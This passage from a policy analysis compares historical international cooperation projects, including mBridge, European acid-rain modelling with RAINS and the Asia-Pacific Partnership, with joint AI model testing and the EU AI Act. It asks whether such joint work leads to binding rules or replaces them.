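mBridge is a platform on which central banks can issue digital money and commercial banks can use it to pay each other across borders. A payment from Thailand to the United Arab Emirates, for example, would no longer have to pass through a chain of other banks. The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, developed it from 2021 with partners in China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the Emirates. Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. By the middle of that year they had a basic working version.

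On 31 October 2024 the head of the BIS, Agustín Carstens, announced that it was leaving Project mBridge. Central Banking's *BIS to hand over Project mBridge to central banks* reported that the project had 31 observers by then. Carstens was answering a question about whether Russia and the other BRICS countries could use mBridge to get around sanctions. He rejected the idea and denied that the decision was political. Zawya's *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge* reported his explanation that the partners could now carry on alone. He also called the platform "not mature enough to start operating" and thought it needed many more years.

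Both statements can be true, since an organisation that develops prototypes has to hand them over at some point. But it is a little odd to leave a project that is years from completion just after a sixth partner has joined. Political pressure is a plausible additional reason, but nothing Carstens said confirms it. Either way, the project did not need the BIS to continue, because the central banks that wanted the platform were already building it.

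mBridge says little about safety, because its main aims were to make payments cheaper, faster and simpler. Its value here is as a warning that a technical project can become politically sensitive because of what others might do with the result. The same could happen to a shared method for finding out what an AI model can do.

### What AI testing has and lacks

Four conditions help to explain why these projects fared so differently. The ratings are rough, and four cases cannot show which condition matters most.

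| Project | Common object to measure | Regulator waiting for the result | Stable funding | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety experiments | Yes | Often | Fairly, while the host can pay | Low to moderate |
| Securing Russian material | Yes | Partly | For about 20 years | High |
| GFIN trials | No | Rarely | Staff time only | Low |
| mBridge | Partly | Central banks as users | Depends on the central banks | High |
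| Joint AI tests | Partly | Rarely | National budgets | Moderate |

No single condition was enough to make a project succeed. The Russian programme was well funded and dealt with material that anyone could count, but politics still ended it. GFIN faced little political risk and involved regulators directly, but they had no common standard for judging a product. The nuclear safety experiments did best overall and have lasted longest.

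AI institutes have an advantage over nuclear engineers because they can all download exactly the same model, whereas engineers have to work out what a small test plant implies for a large reactor. But the institutes usually lack a reference value to check their results against, such as the measured temperature in a nuclear standard problem.

AI institutes could borrow the method of blind prediction. Several institutes would test a model, and each would predict how much it would help beginners complete a harmless laboratory task. Researchers would then run the experiment with beginners, half of them using the model, and compare the results with the predictions. This would be slower and more expensive than running more benchmarks, but it would show which institutes' tests help predict what people can do with a model.

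Most members of the Network test models but have no power to license or ban them. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Office takes part in the joint tests and supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Office could do what the LOFT project did and ask for a test that matches a decision it has to make. Without such a request, the institutes tend to choose tests that help them learn about method, which is useful but easier for governments to ignore.

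The institutes in the Network have their own staff and budgets, and a joint test costs far less than running a reactor, so if one member left, the others could probably carry on. The low cost also gives members less reason to stay. A country that leaves a nuclear project loses early access to data it could not afford to produce alone, while a country that leaves the Network can still read its guide.

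Nuclear safety projects have included governments that are rivals in other areas. China belongs to the Halden fuel project, and Russia did too until its membership was suspended. An accident in one country can turn the public against nuclear power in all of them, so members gain when a rival's reactors become safer. Some AI tests are similar, such as those that check whether an agent leaks private data. Tests of cyberattack skills are closer to the work in Russian weapons laboratories, where each side had to decide how much to show the other.

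The institutes can prepare for a break in cooperation by keeping the work useful to those who remain. The Halden data are still available without the reactor, and the concrete blocks at Mayak did not depend on American visits. The Network's guide and the test questions from its language exercise are already public. Its members would find it harder to replace access to unreleased models, which the American and British institutes obtained through their own relations with the companies.

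## Do joint projects lead to binding rules or take their place?

Joint projects have helped governments write binding rules, but governments have also promoted them as an alternative to such rules. European governments used shared measurements of air pollution to set a legal limit for each country, although this took 17 years. The United States and Australia promoted a set of clean-technology projects as a better approach than the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The joint AI tests resemble the European case in that one of the bodies running them also has a law to enforce.

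### How measurements became national limits

In the 1960s and 1970s, scientists reported that lakes and forests in Scandinavia were becoming acidic, and some blamed pollution from Britain and continental Europe. A government could measure the sulphur that fell on its own territory, but it needed other countries' data to work out where the sulphur came from. EMEP, the European monitoring programme, began collecting this data in 1977.

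| Year | Joint technical work | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | EMEP starts | None |
| 1979 | | Convention on air pollution across borders, with no specific cuts |
| 1983 | Scientists start to build the computer model RAINS | |
| 1984 | | Protocol on paying for EMEP |
| 1985 | | First sulphur protocol, with the same 30 percent cut for every member |
| 1988 | Workshops on how much pollution nature can absorb | |
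| 1992 | Negotiators ask for RAINS scenarios | |
| 1994 | | Second sulphur protocol, with a different limit for each country |
| 1999 | | Gothenburg Protocol, which limits four pollutants |

The first sulphur protocol needed little science, because governments could check a 30 percent cut by knowing only how much each country emitted in 1980 and in 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they agreed on the protocol without an integrated model, one that combines pollution, its effects and the cost of reducing it. A flat rate ignores where the pollution lands and how much harm it does there, even though it looks fair.

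Different limits for different countries required more information, which scientists supplied in four steps:

1. **Where the sulphur lands.** EMEP's model divided Europe into grid squares. IIASA, the international research institute in Austria that built RAINS, used the results to calculate how much of each country's emissions fell on each square.
2. **How much each place can take.** A "critical load" is the amount of pollution that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils neutralise acid and granite soils don't, so critical loads vary a lot. A Nordic programme agreed on definitions in 1986, according to Umweltbundesamt (2016), and workshops under the convention took them up two years later. Scientists then mapped the loads from national data, or from a European database where a country had none, as *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements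 in Europe* describes.
3. **What a cut costs.** RAINS contained each country's expected energy use, the available ways to reduce emissions, and their prices.
4. **Which cuts to make.** RAINS searched for the cheapest combination that met a chosen environmental target.

The first step comes down to a simple sum:

**Sulphur landing on a square = each country's emissions × the share that lands there, added up over all countries, plus natural background**

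Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and 30 percent of A's and 10 percent of B's lands on the same lake district. Ignoring background sulphur, the lakes receive 40 units, and negotiators want to reduce this to 28. If both countries cut their emissions by 30 percent, the lakes receive 9 fewer units from A and 3 fewer from B, which meets the target with 60 units of cuts. A could also meet it alone by cutting 40 units. If each unit costs the same to cut in both countries, the second plan is a third cheaper, but A has to pay for all of it. If B could cut emissions at a quarter of A's price, it would be cheaper to start with B, even though less of its sulphur reaches the lakes.

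Governments still disagreed over who should pay, but these calculations showed each of them what it would pay and what everyone would get in return. Negotiators typically asked for a set of scenarios, studied the results and asked for new ones. They settled on a scenario that closed 60 percent of the gap between 1990 pollution and the critical load, because bringing every square below its critical load was too expensive. For example, a square that received 10 units in 1990 and could tolerate 5 would have to come down to 7.

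*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) reports that a 1992 scenario, which negotiators had requested from the RAINS model, became the basis of the 1994 protocol with minor changes. Under that scenario, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate would fall from 30 percent in 1990 to 7 percent. The new plan saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform 60 percent cut that negotiators had originally planned. Hordijk and Amann both led the work on RAINS, so they are not neutral judges of its importance. Still, the protocol's use of a scenario that negotiators had requested is unusually direct evidence that a technical product shaped a binding rule.

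Both Cold War blocs had to trust the model. IIASA received money from scientific organisations in East and West, its staff came from many countries, and it checked the input data with governments in bilateral meetings. Negotiators could also compare the model's results with those of two other models. At first they worried about errors, but later they argued more about the political assumptions. Some delegates may have raised doubts about the science just to delay a vote until they had more support at home.

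The choice of target also reduced the effect of errors. A model that overestimates pollution everywhere may still estimate the improvement roughly correctly, even though its estimate of the level is wrong, because part of the error cancels out.

After the sulphur protocol, IIASA used RAINS to run 11 rounds of scenarios between 1997 and 1999 for the Gothenburg Protocol and an EU directive on national emission ceilings. The directive was slightly stricter than the Gothenburg Protocol.

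### What else brought emissions down

Hordijk and Amann write that European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60 percent in twenty years. The treaties probably caused only a small part of this fall. Forster (2010) notes in a university course paper, *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, that ten countries had already exceeded the first protocol's target in 1985, the year governments signed it. After 1989, industrial output in Eastern Europe collapsed, and emissions fell with it. Countries that replaced coal with gas or nuclear power also emitted less sulphur, whatever their reasons for switching.

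Forster finds that members' emissions fell about as fast before each protocol as after it, and concludes that the protocols changed behaviour in only a few countries. This comparison may understate the protocols' effect, because without them emissions might have fallen more slowly once countries had made the easy cuts. But Helm and Sprinz also estimate a modest effect for the first protocol, attributing about 8 of the 49 percentage points to cooperation.

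Many governments also had their own reasons to act. By the 1980s, conifers in Germany's Black Forest were losing their needles, so at least one large polluter could see the damage at home.

EMEP gives functionalists some support, because specialists from hostile blocs worked together for years and governments then used their results in a treaty. But it is much clearer that the joint work influenced what the limits were than that it made governments willing to accept limits at all. Governments agreed on the flat 30 percent cut before they had a shared model, and many were already on course to meet it.

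### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate had almost no connection to binding limits on emissions. Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced it in July 2005, less than six months after the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and Canada joined in 2007. The United States and Australia had refused to ratify Kyoto. China, India and South Korea had ratified it, but it did not limit their emissions. Of the six founders, only Japan had to cut its emissions, by 6 percent from their 1990 level.

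According to Yu (2019), in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization*, the Partnership's founders accounted for more than half of the world's economy, population and energy use. Their charter was voluntary and set no emission targets or deadlines. Companies and officials worked in eight task forces. Three dealt with energy supply: cleaner fossil fuels, renewable energy, and power generation and transmission. The others covered aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining and steel. By October 2009 the Partnership had endorsed 175 projects and called 22 of them flagships.

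The projects mainly spread information. Experts visited factories in less advanced countries and recommended improvements, and task forces published handbooks on efficient technology. The steel task force met regularly from April 2006 and shared the results of its energy-saving projects (Fujimoto 2015). Japan chaired it and had a commercial reason to compare factories. Fujimoto cites estimates that Japanese mills were already the most energy-efficient, so a common measure would make Japan look good and put pressure on its competitors.

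One flagship project, a centre of excellence for the cement industry, attracted more than 1,500 researchers and engineers. Yu found that its main outputs were training and workshops, that nobody checked afterwards how much the companies had improved, and that the project ended without filling the gaps in the industry's data. The centre may have saved a lot of energy, but it did not collect the evidence to show it.

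A broader study for the European Commission surveyed participants. Fujiwara (2012), in *Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy*, reports that most valued the contacts and information and found access to existing technology useful. They also said that a lack of money and a limited capacity to collect data were obstacles. Yu agrees that the Partnership was short of money, which left little for research on clean technology and restricted even the information projects. The seven governments concluded that the Partnership had been a success, but participants' satisfaction does not show how much less carbon dioxide their factories emitted.

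The United States ended the Partnership in April 2011, leaving many projects unfinished. The work on power, cement and steel continued in a new programme under the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum founded in 2010 that focuses more on government policy. Yu concludes that a club of governments needs to be useful to the governments themselves. A project that mainly helps companies can easily lose its government sponsors.

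### Did it undercut Kyoto?

American and Australian officials gave critics good reason to suspect that the Partnership was meant to replace the Kyoto Protocol. Robert Zoellick, then the US deputy secretary of state, called it a "better way" than Kyoto's requirements. The Partnership's founding statement promised to complement the protocol and "not replace" it, but Yu interprets this promise as partly a manoeuvre to bring in Japan. The American and Australian governments could also point to the projects when asked what they were doing about climate change.

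Even in the optimistic forecast behind the Partnership, global emissions more than doubled by 2050. The Australian government research bureau that made the forecast estimated that the technologies, if other regions adopted them too, could leave emissions that year about 23 percent lower than they would otherwise be.

However, the Partnership cannot be the reason its two main founders stayed out of Kyoto. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, four years before the Partnership existed, and Australia refused to ratify it in 2002. Membership also did not stop Australia from ratifying Kyoto after a change of government at the end of 2007, and Japan kept its binding target throughout its membership.

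The better evidence of harm comes from the negotiations over what should follow Kyoto. At the UN climate conference in Bali in 2007, Japan used arguments much like the Partnership's to propose targets for individual industries as an alternative to binding national cuts. But Japanese industry had opposed strict limits since the 1990s, and the powerful trade ministry shared many of industry's views. The Partnership probably did more to give these opponents a useful example than to create their opposition.

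In *Is the Asia-Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, Kellow defends the Partnership as a small forum in which the most important countries could come to understand each other. Kyoto had failed to secure commitments from several of them, so on this view the Partnership had little to undermine. China later joined three initiatives of the Clean Energy Ministerial. Yu thinks the Partnership may have prepared the way for this, but admits to having no direct evidence. The Ministerial is also voluntary, so joining its initiatives was not a step towards accepting limits.

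Taplin and McGee (2010) take a middle position in *The Asia-Pacific Partnership*. They list what the Partnership would need to complement Kyoto, including adequate funding, a way to assess emission reductions, and renewed American interest in the UN negotiations. The first two were within the members' control, and the record suggests they did not do enough about either.

Governments that had already decided against limits used the Partnership as an excuse, but a government that accepted limits could be a member without giving them up. Yu also concludes that the Partnership failed to persuade the rest of the world that government action was unnecessary.

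### Joint tests and European AI law

A link between joint AI tests and binding rules should be easiest to find in the EU, because its AI Office both takes part in the tests and enforces the AI Act. The tests cannot have led the EU to regulate, since the Act took effect in August 2024, three months before the Network presented its first joint test. They can only influence how the EU applies the law. Similarly, in the second stage of the air pollution case, scientists helped to refine a system of rules that governments had already created.

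Methods from the tests could enter EU law through the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Regulators therefore need some idea of what that is, and a method that several governments have tried together is an obvious candidate. The Network's guide could help with automated tests.

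The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a second route by which joint projects could influence binding rules. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who do are expected to run valid and reproducible evaluations. The joint tests produced practical lessons on validity and reproducibility, but these are common scientific standards, so their presence in the code doesn't show that the tests influenced it. The two earlier exercises are likelier influences than the third, whose results came out in July 2025, the same month as the code.

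Technical standards are the third route. The OECD notes that the AI Office represents the European Commission in the Network and in two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The office can therefore learn from a joint test and argue for the test's method when those bodies write a standard.

The regulator can also influence the Network. In November 2024 the European Commission announced that the AI Office and the United Kingdom had coordinated the Network's joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. If later EU practice agrees with the statement, the reason may be that the AI Office contributed to both.

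These connections show that methods could move from the tests into law, but proof that they had would have to come from the legal documents. For example, the AI Office might reject a developer's evaluation for setting a token limit too low and cite the joint cyber tests in support. A standard might adopt the Network's advice on checking judge models against human graders. The strongest evidence would be a national regulator that had no rule on a testing method, took part in a joint test and then wrote a rule based on it.

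The claim that joint projects take the place of binding rules needs equally specific evidence. The United States did not sign the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, but this does not show that the joint tests were the reason. It might have opposed the call anyway, just as it had rejected Kyoto before it founded the Partnership. It would be better evidence if an official argued against a proposed law by saying that joint tests already dealt with the danger. Even then, the government might have made its decision for other reasons and used the tests as a convenient argument.

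Joint tests don't have to replace rules. The EU, like Japan in the Partnership, takes part in voluntary projects while keeping its binding obligations. But the same joint test can support regulation in the EU and be used to argue against it elsewhere.

### When each path is likelier

The two historical cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| Condition | European air pollution | Asia-Pacific Partnership | Joint AI tests |
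|---|---|---|---|
| Members that accept binding limits | Many | Japan, later Canada and Australia | The EU |
| Rule-makers who ask for the results | Yes, treaty negotiators | No | The AI Office could |
| Results that translate into limits | Yes, tonnes of sulphur per country | No | Partly |
| Main rivals take part | Yes, both Cold War blocs | Yes, the United States and China | No, China is absent |

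A joint project is more likely to lead to binding rules if some governments already want such rules and their negotiators can commission the analysis they need. The project also has to produce something that a lawyer can write into a rule. This is difficult for AI because test scores have no equivalent of a critical load, the amount of pollution an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm.

A comparative rule would be easier to write. For example, a law could require that a new model be no more likely than its predecessor to help with a cyberattack. An error that affects both measurements equally would partly cancel out, as with the gap in sulphur pollution. But such a rule would not help if the older model was already too dangerous.

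A joint project is more likely to take the place of binding rules if its founders have already rejected a rule and need something to offer instead. The risk grows if the project starts while others are negotiating a treaty on the same problem, and if nobody measures the project's results against the treaty's goal. The Partnership met all of these conditions. Governments could make substitution harder by stating at the start which questions a joint test cannot answer and which decisions it leaves to legislators.

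Both historical cases included rivals, so their participation did not decide the outcome. It would matter more for a global AI treaty. Both blocs accepted RAINS because researchers from each had helped to build it, whereas China would have little reason to trust a method that the Network developed without Chinese involvement. A regional law such as the AI Act doesn't face this problem.

Two cases are enough to show that both paths are possible, but not how common either is. Both cases are well known partly because their outcomes were striking, and many joint projects probably neither lead to a treaty nor block one. National regulators used the results of the nuclear experiments under laws they already had, and this third path may be the most realistic model for the AI Office.

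The sulphur case is also an imperfect guide to AI because polluters often suffered from their own emissions and could buy equipment to reduce them. A company that holds back a powerful model may lose its lead to a competitor, and no comparable fix removes the danger without making the model less useful.

Finally, EMEP had much more time than the Partnership, which lasted five years. When EMEP was five years old, in 1982, Europe still had no binding limit on sulphur, and an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that joint measurement was replacing action. The Network only turned two in November 2026.
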